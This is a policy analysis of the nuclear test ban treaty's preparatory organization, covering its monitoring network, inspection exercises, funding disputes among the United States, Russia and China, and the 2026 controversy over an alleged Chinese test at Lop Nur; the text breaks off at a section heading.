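Eight of the 28 stations are installed but not certified, and seven of those are auxiliary seismic stations. Two infrasound stations are under construction. The Commission is negotiating initial contracts for five more stations, four of them radionuclide stations. Work has not started on the other 13.

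Those 13 must include the four stations that the treaty once placed in India and now lists without a location. Stations planned for Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, which have not signed the treaty, have also lagged behind. Some countries that have signed it have been slow too. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, lists Egypt and Iran among the slow hosts and says that more than half of China's stations were still uncertified in 2020. The one station certified in 2025 was in China.

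Stations in neighbouring countries can partly make up for the missing ones, but less well for weak signals, which may fade before reaching them.

### Sending data without a treaty in force

Lassina Zerbo, the previous Executive Secretary, said in EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb* that the Commission was running the network "as if we were into force". That fairly describes the engineering, but the treaty's duty to provide data does not yet legally bind any host.

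A facility agreement can commit a host to cooperate, but fewer than half of the hosts have one in force. If a station stops sending data, the Secretariat can ask why, offer to repair it and tell the other signatories, but it cannot order the host to turn the station back on.

Whether states must send monitoring data before the treaty is in force became a public issue after 8 August 2019, when an explosion at a military test range in northern Russia released radioactivity. The two nearest Russian radionuclide stations, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data two days later. Two more, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August. The operators reported communication and network problems, but Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was voluntary. Dubna and Kirov resumed later that month and began sending the missing data.

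Thomas DiNanno, a critic of the Commission, wrote in *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO* that the accident had led to the shutdown of a Russian station, potentially to hide information about the fallout. Deliberate interruption is plausible, because four stations were unlikely to break down separately within days of the accident. Still, we cannot tell why the stations stopped from the fact that they later resumed transmitting.

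China's stations have a longer history of missing data. The Secretariat began receiving data from key Chinese stations only on 1 January 2014, the CTBTO announced that month. In 2020 the US State Department accused China of frequently blocking the flow of data. China denied this, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The data centre's logs should show when each station was not sending data, but not whether someone cut the connection or a part failed. Because stations often break down, a government that wants to withhold data can blame a fault.

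DiNanno wants the Commission to hold hosts accountable for running their stations full-time. Entry into force would help, because withholding data would then breach the treaty. But the host would still control the station's power supply, so the best practical protection is other stations that can detect the same event.

### Practising inspections

Until the treaty is in force, the Commission can only practise inspections. The treaty limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres, so inspectors depend on the network to locate a suspected explosion fairly precisely. They can first fly over the area, then look for aftershocks, radioactivity and signs of an underground cavity.

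The Commission trains surrogate inspectors, whom the signatories nominate. At the end of 2025 it had 96 trainees and another 140 people on its roster, from 74 signatories. Its engineers also test equipment. In autumn 2025, experts from seven states surveyed a cave area in Slovakia and tried out distributed acoustic sensing, a new technique that uses a fibre-optic cable to detect vibrations. China provided much of the technical support.

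Full-scale exercises are rare. The first took place in Kazakhstan in 2008. The second, in Jordan in 2014, lasted five weeks and required about 150 tonnes of equipment. A later research paper on both exercises recommended improving logistics and the way inspectors combine their data, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

Sri Lanka was supposed to host the third exercise, but in February 2025 it told the other members that it could not. Namibia, which had offered to host in 2022, took its place, and the Commission moved the exercise to 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reported in October that the exercise had begun, with about 250 experts and a temporary base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. It was due to run from 10 October to 20 November.

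By 16 October, teams were searching about 900 square kilometres for sites the organizers had planted (Hartman, 2026, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*). The N$150 million cost in the headline is roughly $9 million. The Commission had not published an evaluation by early December, so it is too early to say how well the inspectors did.

The exercise could test whether the teams and instruments worked together, but it was easier than a real inspection in two ways. Some of the equipment came by sea, whereas the treaty requires a team to arrive within six days of a request. The Secretariat has started to address this, and in 2025 it received five pods for carrying inspection equipment on cargo aircraft. The second difference, which is harder to remove, is that Namibia had invited the inspectors, while a state suspected of testing might obstruct them.

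The rules for inspections are also unfinished. The signatories are still working on the draft operational manual, nearly thirty years after the Commission began. For the Namibian exercise, the Secretariat froze one version so that everyone could train with the same text.

### Equipment past its design life

The Commission was created to build the monitoring network, but now has to replace its old stations. A permanent organization would by now be responsible for this work if the treaty had entered into force as soon as the founders expected.

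The oldest hydrophone station is 26 years old and the median is 20, according to CTBTO's *Hydroacoustic Supplier Event 2026* (2026). The Commission's standard design life for the underwater parts is at least 20 years without maintenance. Some equipment will last much longer, as the northern hydrophones at Diego Garcia did, but the Secretariat cannot rely on that.

The problem extends to the other technologies. *The development of a long term strategy* (Pérez Campos and Grobbelaar, 2025) puts 36% of stations at the replacement stage of their life cycle and another 9% at the major improvement stage. Spare parts are running low, and some specialist suppliers may disappear. Because the Commission built so many stations within a few years of each other, many may fail at about the same time.

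A weaker network would miss some events and locate others less precisely. If the area of uncertainty around an event exceeded 1,000 square kilometres, a single inspection could not cover it. Old equipment could also make the data harder to authenticate, which would give a suspected government grounds to dispute them.

In 2023 the Secretariat proposed a two-stage plan to sustain the monitoring network. The first stage covered the most pressing needs for 2024 and 2025. For the longer term, Pérez Campos and her colleagues have estimated how long each component should last, using manufacturers' figures, operators' experience and about twenty years of failure records. They want to replace equipment before it fails, and have assessed the network's needs for the twenty years from 2026.

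The Secretariat gives priority to replacing parts that fail often or whose failure would put a station out of action for a long time. It leaves reliable parts in place, even past their planned expiry dates. It is also developing hydroacoustic stations with separate modules, so that engineers could repair an underwater section without replacing the whole system.

The members have yet to settle how to pay for the second stage. The Secretariat gave them options and costs in 2025, but the members froze the budget for 2026 and 2027. In May 2026 the EU asked them to continue discussing the options. Pérez Campos and Grobbelaar describe a "critical funding gap" and expect the Secretariat to rely more on national resources and voluntary help. Donors may well pay for a dramatic repair at sea, but they are less likely to keep paying for routine work such as replacing ageing digitizers, the devices that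 convert a sensor's signal into data.

The present pace is slow. Of the 13 projects completed in 2025, 11 were at stations and two replaced separate gas-detection systems. At 11 station projects a year, the Commission would need almost 27 years to complete one at each of its 293 certified stations. The pace could increase as the projects under way are finished, but many of those will take more than one year.

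### Telling a ready network from an installed one

The number of certified stations is a poor measure of readiness because a station can keep its certification after it stops working. In June 2017, Crozet became the last of the eleven hydroacoustic stations to be certified, and the CTBTO (2017) announced that the network was complete. But the northern half of the Diego Garcia station had been out of operation for three years by then, and it remained so for nine more.

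An overseer should therefore ask how much usable data each station has delivered over the past year, and check what the figures leave out. For example, the link between the stations and Vienna is supposed to be available 99.5% of the time, but in 2025 it was available only 96.6% of the time. The Secretariat also gives an adjusted figure of 99.6%, which excludes sites with long power cuts or maintenance work. The adjusted figure is a fair way to judge the communications contractor, but the lower one is more useful for judging whether the network could detect a test, since a station without power provides no data.

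The age of a certification also matters, because many certified stations still rely on equipment from their original installation. Pérez Campos treats revalidation as a rough guide to how much equipment the Commission has replaced. Her chart for 2000 to 2024 shows 60 revalidated stations, compared with 273 certified ones, though some of those not revalidated have equipment too new to need replacing.

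A high overall count can also hide a shortage of one kind of detector. Radioactive gases may provide the best evidence that an underground explosion was nuclear. By the end of 2025, the Commission had certified only 26 of the 40 systems it plans for detecting these gases (65%), compared with 91% of all stations. It had also certified only five of the 16 laboratories for gas analysis.

The hardest test is to run everything together and let outsiders judge the result. The data centre has a seven-phase plan for this. The Secretariat completed a large trial in 2024, and six experts nominated by Australia, Bolivia, Egypt, Italy, Mauritania and Spain evaluated it. In 2025 the Secretariat was still drafting the validation and acceptance plan for the sixth phase. A useful next trial would switch off several stations without warning, preferably all in one country, to see whether the analysts could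 still detect and locate a small explosion there.

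## Keeping major powers in when they will not ratify

The United States, Russia and China together owe about 45% of the Commission's budget and host about a quarter of its planned stations and laboratories, but none of them currently counts towards the treaty's entry into force. The United States Senate voted against ratification in 1999, China has signed but never ratified, and Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. All three have remained members of the Commission, often for reasons largely unrelated to their views of the treaty.

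### Twelve days in the Senate

President Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until the committee had voted on two unrelated sets of agreements, which Clinton had not yet submitted. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked for hearings, and in September one of them threatened to hold up other business. The majority leader, Trent Lott, then surprised the Democrats by calling for a quick vote. He was confident that the Republicans already had the votes to defeat the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

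The Democrats could take that vote or wait for the next Congress. On 1 October they agreed to only 18 hours of floor debate before a vote on 12 October. Each party could propose one amendment, so the administration had little chance to win over doubters by adding conditions. Committees held three days of hearings, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the Senate floor.

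Senators disagreed about whether the United States could detect cheating. The Central Intelligence Agency could not tell whether Russia was carrying out very small nuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. Clinton accepted that such tests were hard to detect, but argued that the treaty would add 321 monitoring stations and the right to request inspections. His defense secretary, William Cohen, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Henry Shelton, said that tests small enough to escape detection were not militarily significant.

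They also disagreed about American weapons. The government planned to keep old warheads reliable through "stockpile stewardship", by inspecting them, experimenting without nuclear explosions, and simulating explosions on computers. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, testified that confidence in the arsenal would inevitably decline without tests. He pointed out that the ban would be permanent, but the stewardship program would not be fully ready for ten years. The directors of the three weapons laboratories spoke of "uncharted waters", then issued a joint statement that they were confident of maintaining the deterrent without testing if the program, which cost $4.5 billion a year, had full and lasting support. The administration also said that if the government could no longer certify a critical type of weapon, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test.

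Within days, both sides knew that the treaty would not get the 67 votes it needed. Lott was willing to postpone the vote if Clinton requested it and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton requested the postponement but would not make the promise. On 12 October Lott and the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, tentatively agreed on a compromise, but any change to the timetable needed the consent of all 100 senators, and a few conservatives refused.

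The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October by 51 votes to 48. Forty-four Democrats and four Republicans voted for it, and 50 Republicans and one independent voted against. Robert Byrd, a Democrat, answered "present".

Clinton blamed partisanship for the defeat. Lott replied that thoughtful senators had found the treaty unverifiable and "fundamentally flawed", and *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* (Owens, 1999) defended the result in similar terms. Both explanations have some merit. The day before the vote, 62 senators had signed a letter saying that they would rather delay it, including Richard Lugar, John Warner and Pete Domenici, who all then voted against the treaty. The opposition was therefore less settled than the result suggests, but there is no evidence that 19 more senators would have supported the treaty after a longer debate.

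### What the vote changed in law

The Senate vote denied Clinton the consent he needed to ratify, but it did not cancel his signature. The treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee, where it remains, and a later Senate could vote on it again. Clinton also continued the American moratorium on testing, a separate policy in place since 1992.

The United States' position in Vienna did not change either. As a signatory, it kept its seat and vote, still had to pay its contribution, and remained under a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A clear refusal to join would have ended that duty, but the Senate's vote is hard to read as one because Clinton said within hours that the fight for the treaty was "far from over".

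The United States has received data from the treaty's monitoring network ever since the Senate rejected the treaty. Supporters of the treaty had feared otherwise, and the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* argued that the Senate had denied the country the benefits of both monitoring and inspections. Only the inspections have been unavailable, and no state can use those yet.

### The National Academies' answer

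The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, studied the technical arguments in 2002 and again in 2012. The 2002 committee concluded that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons without testing, provided it paid for the work and kept it properly focused. The committee also found that monitors could detect and identify any explosion of at least one kiloton, anywhere, if the tester made no special effort to hide it. A state might muffle the shock by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, but could not count on hiding an explosion larger than one or two kilotons.

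The 2012 study was more optimistic. The committee found that stewardship had gone better than expected and that seismic monitoring had improved a good deal. Other states might still conduct very small tests undetected, but the committee did not think the United States would have to resume testing in response. The study took no position on ratification. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares reports for members of Congress, noted that year that the study had critics. One of them, Jack Murphy of the defense contractor SAIC, wrote a paper disputing some of its technical points.

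These findings are stronger evidence against Schlesinger's argument than against the senators' concern about cheating. He predicted an inevitable decline in confidence, and two expert committees did not find one, although they could not rule out a future one. On cheating, the committees agreed with the critics that some tests could escape detection but disagreed about how much that matters. A senator who wants proof that nobody is testing at any yield will not get it from a better network. The current dispute over what happened at Lop Nur in 2020 concerns an event of this kind, where the network cannot rule out a test.

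### Why Washington kept paying

President George W. Bush opposed the treaty, but his administration chose to keep funding the monitoring network. The Arms Control Association, citing internal documents, reported that the administration would not fund or take part in work on inspections.

Officials still disagreed about how much the Commission was worth. The Washington Times (2007) reported that most of the political appointees who dealt with the Commission were untroubled by unpaid bills, pointing out that the United States would receive the stations' data whether it paid or not. Intelligence officials and some civil servants answered that the Commission could put sensors in places such as Iran and China, where the United States could not. One official also wanted American "eyes and ears" in the organization, and said that no Americans could work there until the government paid its arrears.

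Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association illustrated the network's value with a recent example, North Korea's first test in October 2006. The station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive material confirming that the explosion had been nuclear, which seismometers alone could not have shown. But Canada is a close ally and would presumably have shared such a finding anyway. The argument about access is stronger for stations in China, Russia and Central Asia, provided they are sending data.

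### Arrears, recovery and new limits

From 2002 the Bush administration withheld the part of its contribution meant for inspection work, about $800,000 a year. By May 2007 the United States owed $38 million and had lost its vote under the 365-day rule. The withheld inspection money can account for only about $5 million of that debt, and most of the rest came from ordinary budgeting. In 2006 the State Department requested $14 million towards dues of about $23 million, because it was making cuts everywhere. The next year it meant to ask for more, but missed an internal deadline. Congress had approved another $14 million that could have saved the vote, and officials could not explain why nobody had sent it to Vienna.

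Later administrations asked Congress for much more. The amounts below are requests, not payments, and the US budget year starts in October of the previous calendar year.

| Budget year | Request for the Commission |
|---|---|
| 2006 | $14 million |
| 2008 | $18 million |
| 2014 | $31.0 million, plus $1.0 million as a special contribution |
| 2016 | $33.0 million |
| 2018 | $31.0 million |

The figures for 2014 and 2016 come from the Congressional Research Service. The United States had its vote back by October 2020, when it helped defeat Russia's proposal on members in arrears.

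Donald Trump's first administration requested the full assessed contribution for fiscal year 2018, according to Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Funding Included in State FY 2018 Budget Request*. In April 2017, his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, had joined the other G7 foreign ministers in praising the verification system, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Support for the CTBTO Enhances U.S. and Global Security* pointed out.

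Congress imposed the new limits. In September 2016, the UN Security Council urged all states to give the Commission their full financial and technical support. Some Republicans saw this as a way to tie the United States to a treaty the Senate had rejected. Representative Joe Wilson and Senator Tom Cotton introduced bills to restrict the Commission's funding soon afterwards and again in 2017. The House turned Wilson's second bill into an amendment to the annual defense act (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *CTBTO Preparatory Commission Verification Regime at Risk*, 2017). The final act barred American contributions except those related to the monitoring network.

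The Arms Control Association's *Final NDAA Restricts CTBTO Funding* said the limit might make little difference to the network's total funding but would send an unhelpful signal. The budget figures support the first point. The United States owes less than a quarter of the Commission's budget and verification takes about four fifths of it, so the Secretariat can spend all the American money on the network and use other members' contributions for staff training, legal work and other activities. The limit would have a practical effect only if the United States also cut its payment by the share that goes to other work, as the Bush administration did with inspections.

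The recent shortfall, probably more than $15 million at the end of 2025, is much larger than that. The United States lost its vote again unless it settled the balance early in 2026 or the other members excused it. On 23 August 2026, the CTBTO listed 95 states that had paid in full for the current year and 27 that had paid in part, and the United States was on neither list. This does not prove that it refused to pay, because it could still have paid in the autumn, and any money it sent earlier in the year might have gone towards the 2025 debt.

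The outlook for 2027 is no better. The administration asked Congress for 26.8% less for diplomacy and related programs than it had provided for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs*. If Congress agreed and spread the cut evenly, a $31 million contribution would fall to about $23 million. But Congress could spread it unevenly, and the Commission's share is a tiny part of the $37.8 billion request.

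### Thomas DiNanno's case against the Commission

DiNanno made the fullest American case against the Commission while he was an adjunct fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He proposed attaching goals and measures to American funding rather than leaving, and he objected to three things in particular.

His first complaint was that an "interim" organization had lasted nearly three decades and taken hundreds of millions of dollars from American taxpayers. The complaint has some force, because no review is compulsory. But the United States helps to cause the delay, since its ratification is among those needed before the Commission can hand over to its successor.

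He also called the American contribution double payment, because the Pentagon pays to run the monitoring stations on American territory while the State Department pays the Commission in Vienna, which helps to run stations elsewhere. He proposed that the United States cover only its usual share of the cost of its own stations and get the rest from the Commission. His facts are broadly right. A Pentagon budget text in HigherGov's *Counter Weapons of Mass Destruction Systems Development* includes a program to sustain the American part of the network, but that program also supplies data to American users, so the Commission is not the only beneficiary. If the United States wants the Commission to pay, it could seek the kind of operating contract that other hosts have, and would probably have to accept closer supervision from the Secretariat. The other members would then pay more, which is a fair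 subject for negotiation but a difficult one while the United States is in arrears.

DiNanno's third objection was that nobody holds violators to account. He accused Russia and China of interrupting data from their monitoring stations, and criticized Robert Floyd, the Executive Secretary, for failing to confront them over suspected tests. Floyd had told an interviewer that he was not aware of any detailed American information to support the accusations against Russia. The treaty's remedies are not available until it enters into force, and the American government has refused to pay even for preparing inspections. Accusations from Floyd would not help much either, because an accused state that hosts stations could respond by switching them off.

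His request for clear measures is easier to support, because a large contributor can reasonably ask for better figures than the number of certified stations.

Finally, DiNanno argued that the United States has no obligations under the treaty because the Bush administration publicly renounced them. That administration certainly did not intend to ratify, but it never formally renounced the US signature, as it did with the International Criminal Court in May 2002 by notifying the United Nations that the United States would not join. In September 2016 the United States also joined the other four permanent members of the Security Council in stating that a nuclear test would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) notes. It would have had little reason to do so if it thought its obligations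 had already ended.

These views matter more now that DiNanno is Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security. In his March 2026 Senate testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) called agreements without verification and enforcement an "illusion of security" and repeated a promise to reassess any agreement that constrains the United States. The Commission only partly meets that standard, since it provides much of the verification but none of the enforcement. The United States has nevertheless remained a signatory during his tenure, and it was one of the main donors for the undersea repair at Diego Garcia in June 2026, though it may have committed that money earlier.

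### Russia's withdrawal of its ratification

In October 2023 President Vladimir Putin suggested that Russia could mirror the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it, by revoking its own ratification. Both houses of parliament approved the revocation without a vote against, and Putin signed it into law on 2 November. Mikhail Ulyanov, the Russian ambassador in Vienna, said that Russia wanted to be on an equal footing with the United States and did not intend to resume testing. The government said it would test only if the United States did so first.

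Russia said it would remain a signatory and keep its stations running. It also paid its 2025 bill in full by the end of that year, and had paid part of its 2026 bill by late August 2026.

Kimball called Russia's withdrawal of its ratification a "backward step" in remarks for the Arms Control Association in September 2026. In practice, Russia lost only its part in decisions at the ratifying states' conferences, because the ban was not yet in force and Russia still has its duty as a signatory. Withdrawing let it present itself as America's equal and remind other governments that the Senate had never approved the treaty.

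The Commission made it easier for Russia to revoke its ratification by allowing states that have only signed the treaty to be members. If membership had required ratification, Russia would have lost its seat and might have hesitated. But that rule would also have kept out the United States and China from the beginning, leaving the Commission with far less money and a large gap in its monitoring network. Admitting signatories was still the better choice, although it leaves a state with little to lose by revoking its ratification.

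### China's position

China signed the treaty the day it opened for signature and has never rejected it. For more than twenty years its government has supported entry into force and said the legislature is considering ratification. Many outside experts assume China is waiting for the United States to ratify. Both China and Russia condemned the US Senate's 1999 vote against ratification, and each has since been able to use that vote to compare itself favorably with the United States.

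| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Rejected by the Senate in 1999 | Ratified in 2000, withdrew in 2023 | Signed only |
| Planned stations and laboratories | 38 | 32 | 12 |
| 2025 bill at the end of the year | Part paid | Paid in full | Paid in full |
| 2026 bill on 23 August | No payment listed | Part paid | Part paid |

China pays its dues more regularly than the United States, but it has been slow to bring its stations into the network. A secretive government may find it easier to pay than to let foreign technicians install sensors that could record its own tests, so a host can pay on time to look cooperative while delaying work on its stations.

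China's contributions give it more influence than it used to have. Its rate on the UN scale of assessments rose from about 1% in 1999 to about 20% now. If China stopped paying today, the Commission would lose almost as much money as if the United States stopped.

### What holds a non-ratifier in, and what would make it leave

Membership costs these governments little and barely constrains them. Even DiNanno, who put the American contribution at $29 million a year, called it a relatively small investment compared with a $700 million bomber. A member receives data from countries that would never admit its own sensors, and has a say in the budget, the choice of the Executive Secretary and the draft rules for inspections. Some of these benefits depend on what other members do. The United States would be less interested in the network if Russian and Chinese stations stopped sending data, and Russia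 and China would have less reason to host stations if the United States stopped supplying data from its own.

Payment does less to keep members in, because a member that stops paying loses its vote but keeps the data. Bush's appointees noticed this in 2007. The members could cut off a debtor's data, but this would be risky with a large host, which could cut off its stations in return. It would also hurt poor countries most, since they have few other sources. A milder rule would charge interest on late payments, so that members could no longer use the Commission for free credit.

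Ratification would not guarantee payment either. The United States has ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention but is behind on its dues to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In March 2026 DiNanno told senators that his department was looking for ways to strengthen the OPCW. Deutsch reported that in November the organization's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, warned member states that it was in a "precarious situation".

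If a major power left the Commission altogether, the most likely reason would be that it had decided to resume testing. It might want to end its legal duty as a signatory first, and it would not want its own stations recording the explosion for everyone else. A government might also leave if it came to think its national sensors were good enough, or if the Secretariat began to accuse members publicly. But leaving formally would draw heavy criticism, and the founding resolution has no procedure for it. A government that has lost interest can more easily keep its seat and stop meeting its obligations.

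The other members should therefore watch for a debt that runs into a second year, stations that still send no data after the Secretariat has offered to repair them, and officials who start to describe sending data as voluntary. Russia's deputy foreign minister described it that way in 2019, four years before Russia withdrew its ratification. A formal notice to the United Nations that a state no longer intends to join the treaty would be much more serious, and none of the three has sent one.

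## Upholding the test ban before it is binding law

States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1996. Since the treaty opened for signature, governments have announced explosions on only ten days. India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, Pakistan on 28 and 30 May, and North Korea six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three has signed the treaty, and no signatory has openly tested since signing it.

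On 6 June 1998, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1172, which condemned the nuclear tests by India and Pakistan and demanded that both countries stop testing. The Commission had no certified stations yet, but the scientists' third trial, GSETT-3, was still running. Its seismometers recorded India's explosions of 11 May and Pakistan's explosions on both of its test days. They detected no signal from the two devices, each with a yield below one kiloton, that India said it had set off on 13 May. India may have overstated the yields, but very small tests were evidently hard to detect.

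### Six North Korean tests

The network detected every North Korean test, including the one in October 2006, when the Commission had installed little more than half of its stations and laboratories. The magnitudes below are rounded from the data centre's figures.

| Test | Magnitude | Seismic stations that recorded it | Radioactive gas found by the network | Security Council response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
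| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | Xenon in northern Canada, about two weeks later | Resolution 1718, after 5 days: first sanctions, on arms and luxury goods |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 61 | None | Resolution 1874, after 18 days: wider arms embargo, cargo inspections |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 94 | Xenon in Japan, 55 days later | Resolution 2094, after 23 days: limits on banking and cash transfers |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | About 100 | Nothing conclusive | Resolution 2270, after 56 days: inspection of all cargo, limits on mineral exports |
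| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | More than 100 | Nothing conclusive | Resolution 2321, after 82 days: cap on coal exports |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | More than 100 | Nothing conclusive | Resolution 2375, after 8 days: cap on fuel imports, ban on textile exports |

Signatories received a first automatic estimate of the time, place and size of North Korea's 2006 and 2009 nuclear tests within about two hours, and of its 2013 test in little more than one hour. The same automatic system processed the three later tests. A signatory with a direct feed can see the raw signals within minutes.

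The monitoring network had little effect on how quickly the Security Council acted. The Council took longest to respond to the fifth test, which more than a hundred stations had recorded, because its permanent members had to agree on how far to restrict North Korea's trade. North Korea also announced each test, so the Council did not need the network to learn that one had happened.

The data were more useful for checking North Korea's claims. In January 2016 it said it had exploded a hydrogen bomb, but the seismic signal was slightly weaker than the 2013 test's, and many governments doubted the claim. In 2017 it made the same claim about a far larger explosion, and the seismic evidence was at least consistent with it.

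### How monitoring supports a promise

A state that wants to test in secret has to estimate its chance of being caught. The 2012 National Academies study, as Chalmers and Wingo report, found that a tester who wanted 90% confidence of evading the seismic network would have to stay below 100 tons. Robert Floyd, the Executive Secretary, says the network can reliably identify tests of about 500 tonnes or more. A tester should therefore expect to be caught above 500 tonnes, and between 100 and 500 it could not be confident of evading detection.

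Shared data also help a wrongly accused state. On 16 August 1997 instruments recorded a small tremor near Russia's Arctic test site, and American officials suspected a nuclear test. Seismologists in several countries, using open data that included recordings from GSETT-3, placed it under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site. In November the Central Intelligence Agency accepted that the tremor had not come from the test site. Without those recordings, the suspicion would probably have lasted until the Senate debate two years later.

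The Commission, which includes the United States, Russia and China, gives governments a place to condemn a test together. Governments also repeat their support for the ban in General Assembly resolutions and on an annual day against nuclear tests. At the 2026 event, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that even contemplating new tests was dangerous, the Associated Press reported. Governments can make such statements easily, but one that later wants to test has to contradict what it said.

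The habit weakened in late 2025, when the United States alone voted against a General Assembly resolution on the treaty. The Bush administration had voted against the Assembly's annual test-ban resolution several times in the 2000s, so *Tried and tested*, a European Leadership Network paper (Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues, 2025), is wrong to call this the first such American vote. American policy had returned to an earlier position, which had not led to a test.

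### Resolution 2310 and its critics

The most formal of these statements is Security Council resolution 2310 of 23 September 2016, the first the Council devoted to the treaty. Fourteen members voted for it and Egypt abstained. The Arms Control Association counts 42 co-sponsors, including Israel, which has not ratified the treaty. The Council's resolution 1887 of 2009 had already called on all states to refrain from testing. Resolution 2310 urged the states that had not ratified to do so, and urged all states to support the Secretariat. It also took note of the five nuclear powers' statement, made a week earlier, that a test would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

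Egypt argued that the Council was the wrong place to deal with the treaty and that the resolution neglected disarmament. Both points have some merit, since the Council's five permanent members all have nuclear weapons and the resolution did nothing to reduce their arsenals.

The resolution urges and calls on states to act but imposes no obligation, and the duty it refers to already applied to signatories. Republicans who saw it as a way to bind the United States to the rejected treaty misread it, though they were right that President Barack Obama's administration wanted to make that existing duty harder to disown.

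The resolution had little visible effect. No missing state has ratified since, and North Korea tested again within a year.

### From "an equal basis" to Lop Nur

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. The Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and some people took him to mean missiles (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Days later Trump told an interviewer that Russia and China were testing underground and that the United States would test too, according to TWZ. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

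The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired on 5 February 2026. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary responsible for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, one of them on 22 June 2020, and was preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had muffled the explosions because it knew they broke its commitments. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American charge that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In earlier reports, the United States had cited only concerns and "probable" tests or experiments.

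The charge is hard to reconcile with DiNanno's earlier argument that the treaty places no obligations on the United States. Both countries have signed the treaty but not ratified it, so if signing commits China not to test, it also commits the United States.

China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing, and urged the United States to renew its commitment to a moratorium. In Geneva later that month, its ambassador, Shen Jian, said China had never broken the treaty, according to Newsday.

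The Washington Times (2026) reported that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, made the same charge against Russia. Russia denies testing. In September 2026 its foreign ministry called Trump's instruction a direct threat to the moratorium and said Russia was still observing its own moratorium, according to RT's *Захарова* (2026).

Yeaw also explained that "an equal basis" did not mean a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere. It meant responding to a standard that others had set, and he named China and Russia. The ban is more likely to erode this way than through an open breach. A government that believes its rivals secretly carry out tiny explosions can claim the right to do the same, and outsiders cannot check either side.

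The United States did not act on the threat during the year. It told the other nuclear powers it had proposals on testing, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in September that the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing in 2026, though he believed the White House was still exploring it. By early December no state had announced a nuclear explosion.

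### What the instruments recorded on 22 June 2020

Floyd responded within hours of DiNanno's speech. In his *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), he said the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this. He also gave the 500-tonne detection limit. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, promptly cited the statement as a rebuttal, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

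On 17 February Yeaw disclosed that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion. Floyd (2026) said in a second statement that day that the network had detected two very small events at 9:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart, both far below the 500-tonne level. He said nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

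Yeaw described one explosion, whereas Floyd described two events. The coordinates Floyd gave are about 60 kilometres apart, although locations estimated from such weak signals can have large errors.

Floyd's statements are compatible, but the first was easy to misread. "No event consistent with a test" sounds like a finding of innocence, and China used it as one. If he had begun with the two small events and said their cause was unknown, neither government could have used his words so easily. Even a technical body that does not judge compliance has to consider how people will interpret the details it leaves out.

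NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, also found the signal, and said on 19 February that the event's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces mostly compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slides past rock, produces more shear waves. But some natural earthquakes also show relatively strong compressional waves, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute that the event was a nuclear test.

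Ben Dando, who heads its verification work, said the signal would correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT if it came from an ordinary nuclear test (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). An explosion of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton could produce the same signal if it took place in a large cavity.

Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, found nothing that proved or disproved the charge. Yeaw would not say whether the United States had other intelligence. There may well be some, but the American conclusion is much firmer than the public evidence allows.

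### Why very small explosions escape

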